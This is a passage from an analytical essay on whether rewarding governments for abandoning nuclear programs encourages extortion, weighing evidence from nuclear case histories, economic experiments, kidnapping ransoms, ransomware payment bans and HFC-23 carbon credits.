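Friendly policies do better than hostile ones here, but they are associated with program growth as well as shrinkage. Suppose that, for every 100 programs that stay the same size in a year, two normally shrink and five grow. With diplomatic engagement, about 18 would shrink and 23 or 24 would grow. Growth would still be more common, although shrinkage would increase by a larger proportion. Diplomats may also seek out governments whose programs are already changing, so engagement may not have caused all of the change.

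Foreign aid is the most relevant row for an argument about payment, and Petrovics reports no effect for it in either direction. Talks and cooperation agreements may bring rewards, but they also bring contact, information and a lasting relationship. Petrovics (2021) emphasizes these in *The Right Tool*, concluding that overtures work best when they offer "enduring peacetime commitments." This is closer to Lawrence's idea of the North Korean reactors as a bond than to a simple purchase.

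The relevant sample is also much smaller than the full 8,010 observations. Bleek's count of 17 programs includes those of the five recognized nuclear powers, which leaves about a dozen. Even if all twelve had run for the full 68 years, they would supply only 816 observations, and most ran for far less time. Because Petrovics measures enrichment, North Korea's eight-year freeze on plutonium would not count as a success.

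Reardon (2010), in *Nuclear Bargaining*, examines three cases in detail and finds that inducements worked in North Korea, South Korea and Libya, while sanctions worked only in South Korea, an American ally. Threats and sanctions against the two adversaries led to escalation. He argues that an offer works by strengthening the people inside the other government who already favor a deal. Counting North Korea as a success is reasonable if the offer only had to win a freeze, but less so if the freeze had to last. Reardon says the theory needs a broader test.

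None of this work can settle the imitation claim, because the studies begin with states that already have programs. Suppose ten such states exist and payment persuades six of them to stop. If the payments also tempt four more states to start programs just to sell them, and all four sell, then ten of fourteen programs end. The success rate would rise from 60 to 71 percent, so extortion would make the policy look better. Detecting it would require studying the states that had no program when the payments began.

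### When leverage peaks

Several governments have stopped just short of a bomb and stayed there, sometimes for decades. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, lists the usual explanations: some fear the consequences of going further, some are improving their ability to build many weapons quickly, some mainly want nuclear energy, and some are undecided. He adds that governments also wait because the technology is useful in bargaining.

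A state that uses its program this way has to persuade others both that it might build a bomb and that it will not build one if they meet its demands. Hardly anyone believes the threat before the state can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Once it has its first plant, the threat becomes serious, while the program is still small enough for the state to limit it convincingly. As the program grows, the threat becomes stronger but the promise becomes harder to believe, because the state would have to accept more intrusive limits or dismantle more equipment, and a mature program is harder to redirect. Volpe concludes that leverage peaks when a state first acquires enrichment or reprocessing.

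For example, suppose the payer would lose 100 if a rival got a bomb. The payer should offer at most 100 times the amount by which a deal reduces the chance of that happening.

| State of the program | Chance of a bomb without a deal | Chance of a bomb with a deal | Most the payer should offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enrichment or reprocessing | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5 |
| First plant running | 0.60 | 0.15 | 45 |
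| Several plants running | 0.80 | 0.50 | 30 |
| Bomb only weeks away | 0.95 | 0.80 | 15 |

The delay claim depends on more capability always bringing a higher price. In the table, it does so only up to the first plant, and a state that kept building after that would lose money. But this result depends on the chance of a bomb under a deal, shown in the third column. If inspections could hold that chance to 0.15 at every later stage, the last two offers would be 65 and 80, and waiting would pay. Anything that makes a late promise easier to trust therefore also increases the reward for delay.

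Bas and Coe expect generous late deals because they think the threat of an immediate attack makes a late promise believable. In Volpe's examples, by contrast, North Korea bargained away its plutonium production in 1994, when its program was small, but was reluctant to disable its plants in 2007, after it had tested a bomb. The American ideas reported in 2026 fit his theory less well, although they no longer involved buying the whole program.

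Volpe finds this kind of bargaining in a wide range of countries.

| State | Period | What it sought, on Volpe's account |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1960s | More military help from the United States |
| Japan | 1960s | The return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War |
| Pakistan | Late 1970s and 1980s | More military support from the United States |
| North Korea | Early 1990s | Concessions from the United States |
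| Libya | 2003 | Relief from sanctions |
| Iran | From 2003 | Changes to an unfavorable political position |

Italy, Japan and Pakistan had all bargained by exploiting a position just short of having the bomb before anyone paid North Korea. In 1975 the Central Intelligence Agency predicted that this practice would become more common. Refusing to pay North Korea therefore could not have kept the idea from other governments.

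Volpe uses archives and interviews to show that governments decided to use their nuclear technology as a bargaining chip, which does not establish that they built it for that purpose. Japan had almost no oil or gas, so a large nuclear industry made sense whatever happened to Okinawa. Its leaders emphasized the possibility of a Japanese bomb while they sought the return of the islands, which the United States handed back in 1972. Washington had other reasons to agree, including its need to keep its bases in Japan on good terms. Afterward, Japanese governing coalitions had to keep the country non-nuclear to stay in power, which made the promise not to build a bomb more durable. Japan has kept the technology and has not built a bomb.

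Pakistan's case gives the critics more support. It received American military aid in the 1980s while continuing to work toward a bomb, and by the end of the decade it could build one. But the United States gave the aid largely in return for Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and it overlooked much of the nuclear work to get that help. Pakistan learned that an ally with something more urgent to offer could keep its program and still receive aid, which is different from learning that it could be paid to stop.

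### Ukraine's price

Ukraine held out for more and did better as a result. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory. In May 1992 Ukraine promised to join the Nonproliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, then spent twenty months bargaining over the terms.

In January 1994, Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations as compensation for the uranium in the warheads. The United States promised money to help with dismantlement. That December, the United States, Britain and Russia also gave written assurances that they would respect Ukraine's borders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* records that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all returned their warheads to Russia in the mid-1990s. Ukraine received the fuel and the money, but Russia later broke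 its assurance about the borders by invading.

Ukraine's case shows that a government can improve its terms by waiting, but not that payment encourages states to build nuclear weapons, because Ukraine inherited its weapons. It also settled nine months before the Agreed Framework, so it was not copying North Korea's example. Part of what Ukraine received was ordinary compensation for valuable uranium. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) does not count Ukraine as a former nuclear power, because it never had operational control of the warheads. Its leverage came largely from its ability to obstruct their removal.

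South Africa, by contrast, built a small arsenal in secret, destroyed it in 1991 and announced this only in 1993. A government that wanted payment would have announced the weapons before destroying them. South Africa wanted to end its isolation, so it may well have expected to benefit, but it disarmed before asking for anything in return.

### Libya and the fear of punishment

Libya announced on December 19, 2003, that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. Its nuclear program was still at an early stage. Under Volpe's theory, this was a good time to trade the program for concessions, because Libya had bought enough enrichment equipment to worry other governments but could still hand all of it over.

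Libya mainly wanted the United States to end its sanctions and its hostility. The UN had also imposed sanctions, because of the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The Security Council lifted them in September 2003, three months before the nuclear announcement, after Libya had agreed to compensate the victims' families. The United States lifted most of its own sanctions in 2004.

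Researchers classify the Libyan outcome differently. Reardon treats it as a success for inducements and a failure for sanctions, while Pauly studies it as a case of coercion. A statistical study could therefore count Libya as evidence for either inducements or coercion, and with about a dozen cases, such choices can affect the result.

The evidence that Libya pursued weapons in order to trade them away is mixed. It sought them for decades before it made a deal, and it bought most of its centrifuge equipment secretly from a Pakistani-led smuggling network. But American officials who met Libyan representatives in 1999 have said the Libyans were already willing to discuss giving up weapons programs. Washington chose to wait until the Lockerbie case was settled. Libya kept buying equipment for the next four years, but it had not turned down an early offer in the hope of a better one.

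States also refuse to stop because they fear being punished even if they comply, as Iraq feared in the 1990s. Pauly gives three reasons for this fear. The opponent may threaten the same punishment over other demands, so a state that gives up its nuclear program still has a dispute over terrorism or missiles. Several governments may be able to impose the punishment, and a deal with one does not bind the rest. A confession may also reveal misconduct that the opponent did not know about and lead to new threats.

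In what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma, anything an opponent does to make its threat more frightening, such as moving troops or passing harsher sanctions laws, also makes its promise to hold back after the target complies harder to believe. American practice probably worsens the problem. Pauly finds that the National Security Strategies since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

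The opponent can reduce each fear. It can attach a separate punishment to each demand, show that it controls allies and legislators who might interfere, or disclose what it already knows. In October 2003 American and allied officials had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy, where they seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya then had less to lose by admitting to the program, because the other side already had part of the proof.

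Pauly's argument weakens the delay claim more than the other two. A state may refuse an early offer because it doubts that stopping will end its punishment, and not, as critics may conclude, because it expects a better offer. A larger offer would not remove that doubt. The target and the state making the offer each fear that the other will accept a concession and then make another demand.

Pauly selected four governments under threat from states that were not their allies, so fear of punishment was likely to be prominent. We can learn little from his cases about a country such as Japan, which faced no comparable threat and still bargained with its nuclear option. A government that fears punishment can also want a reward, and it may ask for more money precisely because it doubts the other side's promises.

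Events in Libya in 2011 strengthened those doubts. Within days of NATO's intervention that March, Iran's supreme leader and North Korea's foreign ministry both publicly called Libya's disarmament a mistake. Governments do watch what happens to one another, as the imitation claim assumes, but these two were pointing to the danger of giving up a program. Both already had programs to defend, so they may have used Libya to justify their position more than they learned from it.

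### Iran

Iran's history, at least until 2018, offers the best support for the delay claim outside North Korea. Its enrichment plant at Natanz became publicly known in August 2002, while it was still under construction. European governments then spent several years trying to persuade Iran to give up enrichment entirely, and in 2006 the UN Security Council ordered it to suspend the work, but Iran kept building.

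In 2015 the United States and five other powers accepted a deal that let Iran continue enriching uranium. Iran had to reduce its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, keep its uranium far below weapons grade and admit more inspectors. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. By refusing earlier demands, Iran had kept an industry that those governments had wanted to close.

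Iran also paid heavily for that result, through years of lost oil sales and restricted access to foreign banks. Volpe, writing in the year of the deal, used Iran as an example of how an advanced nuclear program weakens a state's position. Rivalry between factions in Tehran had made Iran's promises hard to believe for years. He thought Iran could still reassure others if it was willing to give up a lot at the start for modest rewards. Much of what Iran received was relief from sanctions that the program had provoked.

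Iran's nuclear program is hard to explain as only an attempt to get paid for stopping it. The program began during Iran's war with Iraq, long before North Korea was paid, and the government continued it under sanctions that cost far more than any likely reward. Volpe argues that Iran began to bargain with the program in 2003, after its exposure, which suggests that Iran was already building the program before it tried to bargain with it.

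President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began exceeding those limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. It wanted the sanctions lifted again before it would return to the old terms. Iran was therefore seeking a second reward for the same restraint, as in the original complaint, but only after the United States had withdrawn the first.

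Miller warned in 2024 that the United States had become less able to make such bargains because its sanctions were losing force and other governments no longer trusted it to lift them. He thought Iran's leaders might decide to build a bomb, expecting that the United States and Israel would not or could not stop them by force. Military action disabled Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies*, so that expectation would have been wrong.

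Iran had spent more than twenty years near the stage at which Volpe thinks leverage is greatest, and for much of that time it was past it. Other governments now have less reason to wait, because Iran was attacked, and less reason to settle, because its deal collapsed. A government that took both lessons seriously might build in greater secrecy or decide not to start.

### Saudi Arabia's option

Saudi Arabia has bargained over enrichment without having an enrichment plant. American law requires a formal agreement before U.S. companies can export reactors, and the United States and Saudi Arabia disagreed for years over whether the Saudis would give up the right to enrich uranium. In November 2025 the two governments announced that they had finished negotiating on civil nuclear cooperation.

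Under Volpe's theory, a state at this stage should have little leverage, because it could not carry out a threat for years. But Saudi Arabia has had other sources of influence. The United States wanted it to recognize Israel, and in talks during 2023 the Saudis sought American nuclear help and a defense pact in exchange. Washington also had to consider competing suppliers. Miller reports that the decline of the American nuclear industry had reduced Washington's ability to use reactor exports as leverage, and he expected the great powers to be reluctant to press a country they were all courting.

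Saudi leaders have cited Iran as their reason for keeping the option. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. He could mean this and still be using it to get better terms. The damage to Iran's facilities offers a partial test. If fear of Iran is the main motive, Saudi interest in enrichment should decline while Iran is unable to build a bomb. If Saudi Arabia keeps pressing for enrichment and asks for more in return for forgoing it, bargaining becomes a more plausible motive, although national pride and an interest in selling nuclear fuel could lead to the same behavior.

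The neighboring United Arab Emirates settled early, agreeing in 2009 to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, and American officials held up its agreement as a model. But the agreement also entitles the Emirates to terms no less favorable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East, and lets it ask to renegotiate if a neighbor gets more. The Emirates therefore lost little by settling first instead of holding out. If the United States lets Saudi Arabia enrich, it may have to renegotiate restrictions it had already secured from the Emirates.

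## Evidence from experiments, ransoms and pollution credits

Kidnappers and polluting factories collect payments far more often than states with nuclear programs do, and experimenters can repeat the same bargain with one condition changed. Researchers can therefore find effects in these settings that they would miss in the short nuclear record.

### A reputation for toughness

The chain-store models imply that a payer should refuse early demands so that later challengers think it is tough. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested whether people behave this way. One participant played a monopolist for eight periods and faced a different possible competitor in each. As in the models, a "strong" monopolist earned more in any single period by fighting, while a "weak" one earned more by sharing the market.

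Weak monopolists fought every competitor that entered in the early periods, as the theory predicts. They also did so in sessions where the experimenters included no strong monopolists for them to imitate. But several detailed predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model were wrong. People apparently understood that looking tough is profitable without making the calculations the model assumes.

Fighting early is useful only if it keeps later challengers out. In experiments by Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019), reported in *Hunting Unicorns?*, the threat of price cuts after entry discouraged a competitor from entering, and the incumbent could go on charging monopoly prices. The reduced prices stayed above cost, so the incumbent could carry out the threat without selling at a loss.

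Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) think that Jung and colleagues simplified the players' choices so much that the results are weak evidence about real markets. The experiments resemble conflicts between states even less, because a laboratory monopolist who fights one challenger is just as able to fight the next, whereas fighting depletes the governments in Treisman's model. The experiments support the critics' view that people try to build a reputation and that challengers respond to threats, but only where fighting does not reduce a player's ability to fight again.

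### Extorting a partner

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does. When the same two people play many rounds, one of them can follow a rule that makes its own gain a fixed multiple of the other's:

own average payoff − *p* = *m* × (partner's average payoff − *p*).

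Here *p* is what each player earns when neither cooperates, and *m* is greater than 1. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and if only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the other earns 5. If *m* is 3, a partner who always cooperates averages about 1.91 a round, and the extortioner averages about 3.73. The partner does better by giving in than by never cooperating, which would earn it only 1. But the partner can also retaliate by cooperating less, which lowers the extortioner's average by three points for each point the partner gives up.

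Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested extortionate and generous computer programs against people. According to the Max Planck Society's *Extortioners are only temporarily successful*, participants played 60 rounds without knowing that their opponent was a program. The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, but less in total than the generous programs, which let their partners do well. After a while, people facing extortionate programs recognized that their opponent was exploiting them and cooperated less, although this reduced their own earnings too.

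In later experiments, this resistance failed under some conditions. When other researchers ran longer games and told participants that they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. People may have stopped retaliating because they didn't expect a program to learn from being punished. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that a cash bonus for whoever finished ahead also kept extortion going. The extortioners held out, and their partners gave in. A government that cares about outdoing its rival, and not just about its own gains, has a similar reason to hold out.

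*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that players with more power than their partners often exploited them and made a substantial net gain. In most nuclear bargaining the payer is the more powerful side, so the result fits North Korea no better than it fits the U.S. Congress, which added missile conditions to oil that Washington had already promised.

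These games test whether a player can take an unfair share of a joint gain, but no player can create a new danger and then demand payment to remove it. Retaliation is also safer in the laboratory, where a participant who stops cooperating loses a little money, than in a standoff where a payer that stops sending oil may soon face a working reactor.

### Rewards and punishments

Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2002), in *The Carrot or the Stick*, compared rewards with punishments directly. One participant proposed how to split $2.40 with another. One version of the game ended there. In the other three, the second participant could pay to increase the proposer's earnings, to reduce them, or to do either, depending on the version. No pair met twice, so a participant who paid to reward or punish someone could not benefit from it later.

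The chance of a reward alone did little to make proposers more generous. The chance of punishment alone had some effect, and the two together had a very large one. A likely explanation is that a proposer who faces only a possible reward is content to keep nearly all the money. Punishment makes that choice costly, and the reward then gives the proposer a reason to offer more than the minimum.

In a later experiment at Harvard and the Stockholm School of Economics, participants played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund, and rewards increased contributions more than punishments did (Harvard Gazette, 2009). The participants dealt with one another repeatedly, so someone who gave a reward could hope to receive one later, whereas punishment might start a feud. Governments also deal with each other for decades, so the repeated game is the closer comparison, but they cannot always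 count on the other side's next government to return a favor.

Neither experiment tests the critics' main objection, that people will misbehave in order to be offered a reward. Proposers could be stingy, but they could not invent a problem and charge for solving it. The other player also chose whether to reward them and was not bound by an agreement. The results do suggest that a reward works better when refusing it also carries a penalty, at least between strangers.

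### Ransoms and later kidnappings

Kidnappers do create the danger that they demand concessions to end. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, examined whether kidnappings became more frequent after terrorists had won concessions, such as a ransom or the release of prisoners. They divided Western countries into three groups by how often kidnappers won concessions. Their statistical model estimates how often kidnappings occur and allows the underlying rate to jump at dates inferred from the data.

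By the study's estimate, these successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. A group that would otherwise have suffered 10 kidnappings would suffer 16 to 19. For the longer period from 1978 to 2013, the estimate is 26 to 57 percent. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) had already found that past concessions had a stronger effect on later kidnappings than any other factor it examined.

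The groups differed less in practice than their official policies suggest. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Jenkins (2018) reports how often kidnappers gained something.

| Hostages from | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
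| Other European Union countries | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The last two rows overlap because most of the ten countries belong to the European Union. Kidnappers of Americans won concessions in about one in nine cases after 2001, although US policy was to make none. Other governments, employers and families often paid instead. The Reagan administration broke the policy in the 1980s by secretly selling arms to Iran to free Americans held in Lebanon.

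Other researchers doubt that refusing to pay ransoms protects a country's citizens from kidnapping. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) examined 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. *Held Hostage* (2015), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, also found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality. France, which critics often accuse of paying, had no discernible increase in kidnappings.

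Ransom policy seems to matter more after a kidnapping than before it. New America reports that jihadist groups freed 81 percent of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33 percent of Britons and 25 percent of Americans. Jihadists' particular hatred of the United States may explain some of that difference. Still, refusing to pay probably harms current hostages, while the benefit to future travelers is uncertain.

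### Why the kidnapping studies disagree

Brandt and colleagues look at what happens after kidnappers succeed, while New America compares the totals for different nationalities. Those totals do not account for how many citizens of each country were within kidnappers' reach. Suppose country A refuses to pay ransoms, has 100,000 citizens in dangerous places and loses 10 a year to kidnappers. Country B pays, has 50,000 citizens there and loses 8. Country A has more victims, but each of B's citizens there faces a 60 percent higher risk.

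The estimate from Brandt and colleagues has a different weakness, because a third factor could cause both the concessions and the kidnappings. If an armed group takes over a region where many Europeans work, it will capture more of them and collect more ransoms, even if earlier ransoms did nothing to encourage later kidnappings. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers operated in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Counting methods also matter. New America counts people while Brandt and colleagues count incidents, and one incident can involve many people, as when kidnappers in Niger took 22 Italians at once.

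Both sides could also be partly right. If kidnappers often discover a victim's nationality only after the capture, a ransom from one government makes every foreigner a more attractive target. A comparison between nationalities would then show no difference, even though the payment had increased kidnapping overall. Imitation among states could work the same way if a government learned from a deal that such programs can win concessions, regardless of who granted them the first time.

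Refusing to pay would have to prevent many kidnappings before the effect was visible in the American figures. Jenkins counts 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, or about eight a year. With an average that small, chance alone would often produce a year with five or eleven. He tentatively thinks there is stronger evidence that paying encourages kidnapping than that refusing to pay deters it.

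His case histories explain why. Brazil released 15 prisoners in 1969 to free the American ambassador, 40 in June 1970 for the German ambassador, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas seized that December. Argentina's government refused to make concessions, so guerrillas targeted companies instead, and ransoms grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay also refused, but kidnappings continued there, partly because the guerrillas wanted publicity.

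Kidnapping declined in all three countries as their governments crushed the groups responsible, often with great brutality. Jenkins thinks the fate of the kidnappers matters most in determining whether kidnapping continues. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet the crime is rare there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Terrorists may be harder to deter. Brandt and colleagues found that terrorist casualties generally did not reduce kidnappings, and attributed this to the dominance of religious fundamentalists.

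Governments have also collected ransoms. In the 1790s, according to the defense website War on the Rocks, Congress sent $1 million to free American ships and crews from Algiers, and pirates from Tripoli then demanded payment too. The pirates took another 700 Americans over the next twenty years. This is a good example of repeated demands by states, but it is weaker evidence of imitation, because Muslim pirates had been ransoming European captives since the 16th century and already knew it was profitable.

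Suppose nuclear payments encouraged imitation as strongly as ransoms appear to encourage kidnapping, raising each onlooker's chance of starting a program by 64 to 87 percent. In the earlier example with ten onlookers, a deal was a mistake only if it raised each one's chance by more than 20 percentage points. If each already had a 5 percent chance, the increase would be only three or four points. If each had a 30 percent chance, it would be 19 to 26 points, enough to cancel most or all of the deal's value. New nuclear programs have been rare, so 5 percent is probably closer to the truth than 30, but nobody knows whether an estimate from kidnappings applies to states at all.

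### Bans on ransomware payments

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock or steal an organization's data and demand money to restore it or keep it private. Several governments have tried to stop the payments by law. These laws could provide a better test than kidnapping does because ransomware attacks are so frequent.

In January 2025 the UK Home Office proposed banning public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransomware demands, and that July it decided to go ahead. *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*, a February 2026 summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes accompanying proposals for a wider system to prevent payments and a duty to report attacks.

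North Carolina and Florida ban government bodies from paying ransoms to ransomware attackers. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*, North Carolina officials say they believe the law gives attackers less reason to target the state's public bodies. Security researchers who spoke to Government Technology expect that such laws will not reduce attacks. Both views are predictions, and a measured fall in attacks would be much better evidence than either.

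Comparing the two states might show whether such bans deter attacks. StateScoop reports that North Carolina's ban covers schools and the state university, while Florida's leaves out educational institutions. If the ban deters attackers, attacks on schools should fall in North Carolina relative to Florida. But attackers who choose targets by scanning for weak computers may not know or care which state a school is in, much as some kidnappers take whichever foreigner they find.

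Attackers might also switch to victims who can still pay, much as Argentina's guerrillas turned from the government to companies. Attacks on organizations under the ban would then fall while attacks on everyone else rose, so the comparison would exaggerate the ban's benefit. In TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward*, negotiators from the security firm Sygnia warn that some attackers could make more aggressive threats, and that those who want to cause disruption for political reasons would ignore the ban. A payment ban is therefore most likely to work against criminals who want only money.

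### Paying factories to burn a gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. A tonne of HFC-23 traps as much heat as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but a factory can burn it cheaply. Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, a factory in a developing country earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed. Rich countries bought these credits and could count them toward their emissions targets.

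River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, an article by campaigners against the scheme, says that buyers paid about $140,000 for each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed, 70 times the cost of burning it. At those figures, a factory made a profit of about $138,000 a tonne. If it normally produced 3 tonnes of HFC-23 with every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, it could earn another $138,000 by running the process carelessly enough to produce 4 tonnes, without selling any more refrigerant.

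*Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara, 2008) examined how the market worked in its early years. In *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), Wara told the radio program Marketplace that the scheme was directing rich countries' money into this one industry. Equipment to deal with HFC-23 cost only a couple of million dollars per factory, while rich countries had spent billions on the credits. The gas then supplied almost 30 percent of all credits on the market. Wara's figures show that the payments were far too large. This gave factories a reason to produce more waste, but the figures do not prove that they did.

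In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), carbon-market researcher Lambert Schneider used data from the registered projects to compare periods when factories could claim credits with periods when they could not. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when no credits were available. This is a better comparison than any available for kidnapping or nuclear programs, because the same factories faced both conditions.

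Russian factories sold credits under a related scheme, Joint Implementation. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) covers all the Russian projects that destroyed either HFC-23 or sulfur hexafluoride (SF6), an even more powerful greenhouse gas. Every project increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits by producing more. *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (Physics Today, 2015) adds that output of the factories' main products did not rise to match, so growing demand for those products does not explain the extra waste.

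Russian plants received an estimated 28 to 33 million excess credits. At 11,700 credits a tonne, destroying fewer than 3,000 tonnes of HFC-23 would have earned them all.

The factories burned the extra gas, so it did not directly warm the atmosphere, but the credits they earned for burning it allowed buyers to emit more. Suppose a factory used to produce 100 tonnes of gas and release all of it. Once it can sell credits, it produces 150 tonnes, burns it all and sells credits for 150. The factory's own emissions fall by 100, but the buyers may now emit the equivalent of 150 more, so total emissions are 50 higher than they would have been without the scheme. Inspectors could accurately measure the destruction of all 150 tonnes and still miss the problem, because the factory produced 50 of those tonnes only to earn credits for destroying them. The scheme's effect on total emissions depended on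 the baseline, the amount the factory would have released without the scheme.

Rules and oversight affected the outcome. Factories quickly cut their waste when they could not claim credits. According to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Russia and Ukraine could approve their own projects without international oversight and had no incentive to check the quality of the credits. Germany and Poland had tougher emissions targets, so they were careful about the credits they issued, and similar schemes there met strict criteria.

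Schneider proposed a much lower baseline for HFC-23, so that a factory would earn nothing for waste above the level of a well-run plant. The European Union went further and stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013. That removed the reward for burning the ordinary amount of gas as well as the reward for making extra. Unless someone pays or orders a factory to burn its gas, the factory will save money by releasing it.

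This is the clearest case of producers creating a harm to be paid for removing it, and they did it without threatening anyone. It was unusually easy because a company that bought a credit could use it to meet its target whether or not the reduction was real, so it had little reason to check. A government that pays a rival to close a reactor has more reason to check, because it would face the danger if the rival built another.

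### When a threat is worth making

The settings differ in how easily someone can create a harm, collect for ending it and avoid punishment.

| Feature | HFC-23 factories | Ransomware | Kidnapping | Nuclear programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand payment | Registered factories | Many attackers, often anonymous | Many groups, some unknown | A few governments |
| Cost of creating the harm | Very low | Low | Low | High for a new program, much lower for restarting a plant |
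| Price | The same formula for every factory | Different for each victim | Different for each hostage | Different for each deal |
| Penalty | None | Arrest, if the police can find the attacker | Arrest or death, but very unlikely in some countries | Sanctions, isolation or attack |

Anonymity helps an extortioner avoid punishment, but the HFC-23 factories did not need it, since regulators knew every one of them and had approved the payments. Extortion is harder to control when many people can attempt it, because paying one kidnapper may attract a hundred others. Even so, a small group of factories was enough to distort an international market.

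The factories had it especially easy because once the scheme had accepted a factory, each extra tonne earned the same 11,700 credits, and no official had to decide whether it deserved payment. A kidnapper, by contrast, has to bargain each time and may get nothing. Nuclear bargaining also happens one state at a time, so a payer can refuse a government that it suspects of building a nuclear programme only to be paid to give it up. Offering every state the same standing reward would weaken that protection.

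Penalties can outweigh a reward even where payment is common, as ransom kidnapping in the United States shows. Most states that seek nuclear weapons also face penalties, and a new program takes years and a great deal of money. A state that started a program to win a reward would therefore face penalties, delays and expenses that the HFC-23 factories never did. But a state that has already built a reactor and agreed to freeze it can threaten to restart it at little expense, as North Korea did in 1996 and 2008. The conditions that encourage extortion are thus more likely to lead to repeated demands from a state with an intact plant than to new programs in states without one.

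## Tying rewards to verified results

One safeguard against extortion is to pay only after inspectors or instruments confirm a result, such as the sealing or dismantling of a plant. Defenders of rewards argue that such payments do not encourage extortion, because a government gets nothing for promises or threats alone. This answers part of the critics' case, but it does not stop a government from building a plant in order to sell its closure, because inspectors would be confirming a real closure.

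### What inspectors can confirm

Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, argues that governments rarely offer each other rewards for concessions because such deals need actions that both sides can observe and promises that someone can enforce. When the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran, it relied on Iranians to press the Lebanese militias that held American hostages. It could not observe this pressure, so the Iranians could claim to have kept their side of the deal even if few hostages came home.

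Paying only for each hostage released would have removed that excuse. A payer that waits for inspectors to seal a reactor before paying loses nothing if the government merely promises to shut it. Regular inspections also make it harder to cheat later, at least at the plants inspectors know about.

But confirming that a danger is gone doesn't show whether anyone would have created it without the prospect of payment. A hostage's release is about as easy to verify as any outcome, yet militants in Lebanon released three Americans during the arms sales and kidnapped three more in the autumn of 1986. Instruments could accurately measure the destruction of HFC-23, even when a factory had made the gas only to destroy it for credits.

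Inspectors also cannot stop a government from threatening to start again. They might report a broken seal within days, but a government that breaks a seal to get more money wants the payer to know.

Closed governments are especially hard to check. Drezner examined 191 U.S. attempts between 1950 and 1992 to win concessions by offering or withholding aid, 68 of which were offers of a reward. About 34 percent of the offers to nondemocracies failed, compared with 13 percent of those to democracies, where he thinks a free press and opposition parties make cheating easier to detect. Still, most offers to nondemocracies (25 of 38) succeeded. Washington chose which governments to approach, so these rates may not apply to a typical adversary.

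### Paying by installments

Unless both sides deliver at the same moment, one will get what it wants before doing its part and could then break its word. Splitting the exchange into small steps reduces what either side can gain by cheating. A payer that hands over 20 at the start can lose all of it, while one that pays 2 at a time can stop after losing 2.

The Agreed Framework tied rewards to verified results. *Lessons of the Agreed Framework for Using Engagement as a Nonproliferation Tool* (Martin, 1999) describes a series of "checkpoints" at which North Korea would receive benefits. The United States tried to arrange them so that North Korea would always have more to gain by continuing.

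But a schedule of payments eventually ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payer promises a state 20 in ten installments of 2. The state receives each of the first nine after an inspection confirms that a plant is still shut, and the tenth after the plant is demolished. Until the demolition, the state could quit the deal and restart the plant, which would be worth 6 to it. For simplicity, the state values early and late payments equally.

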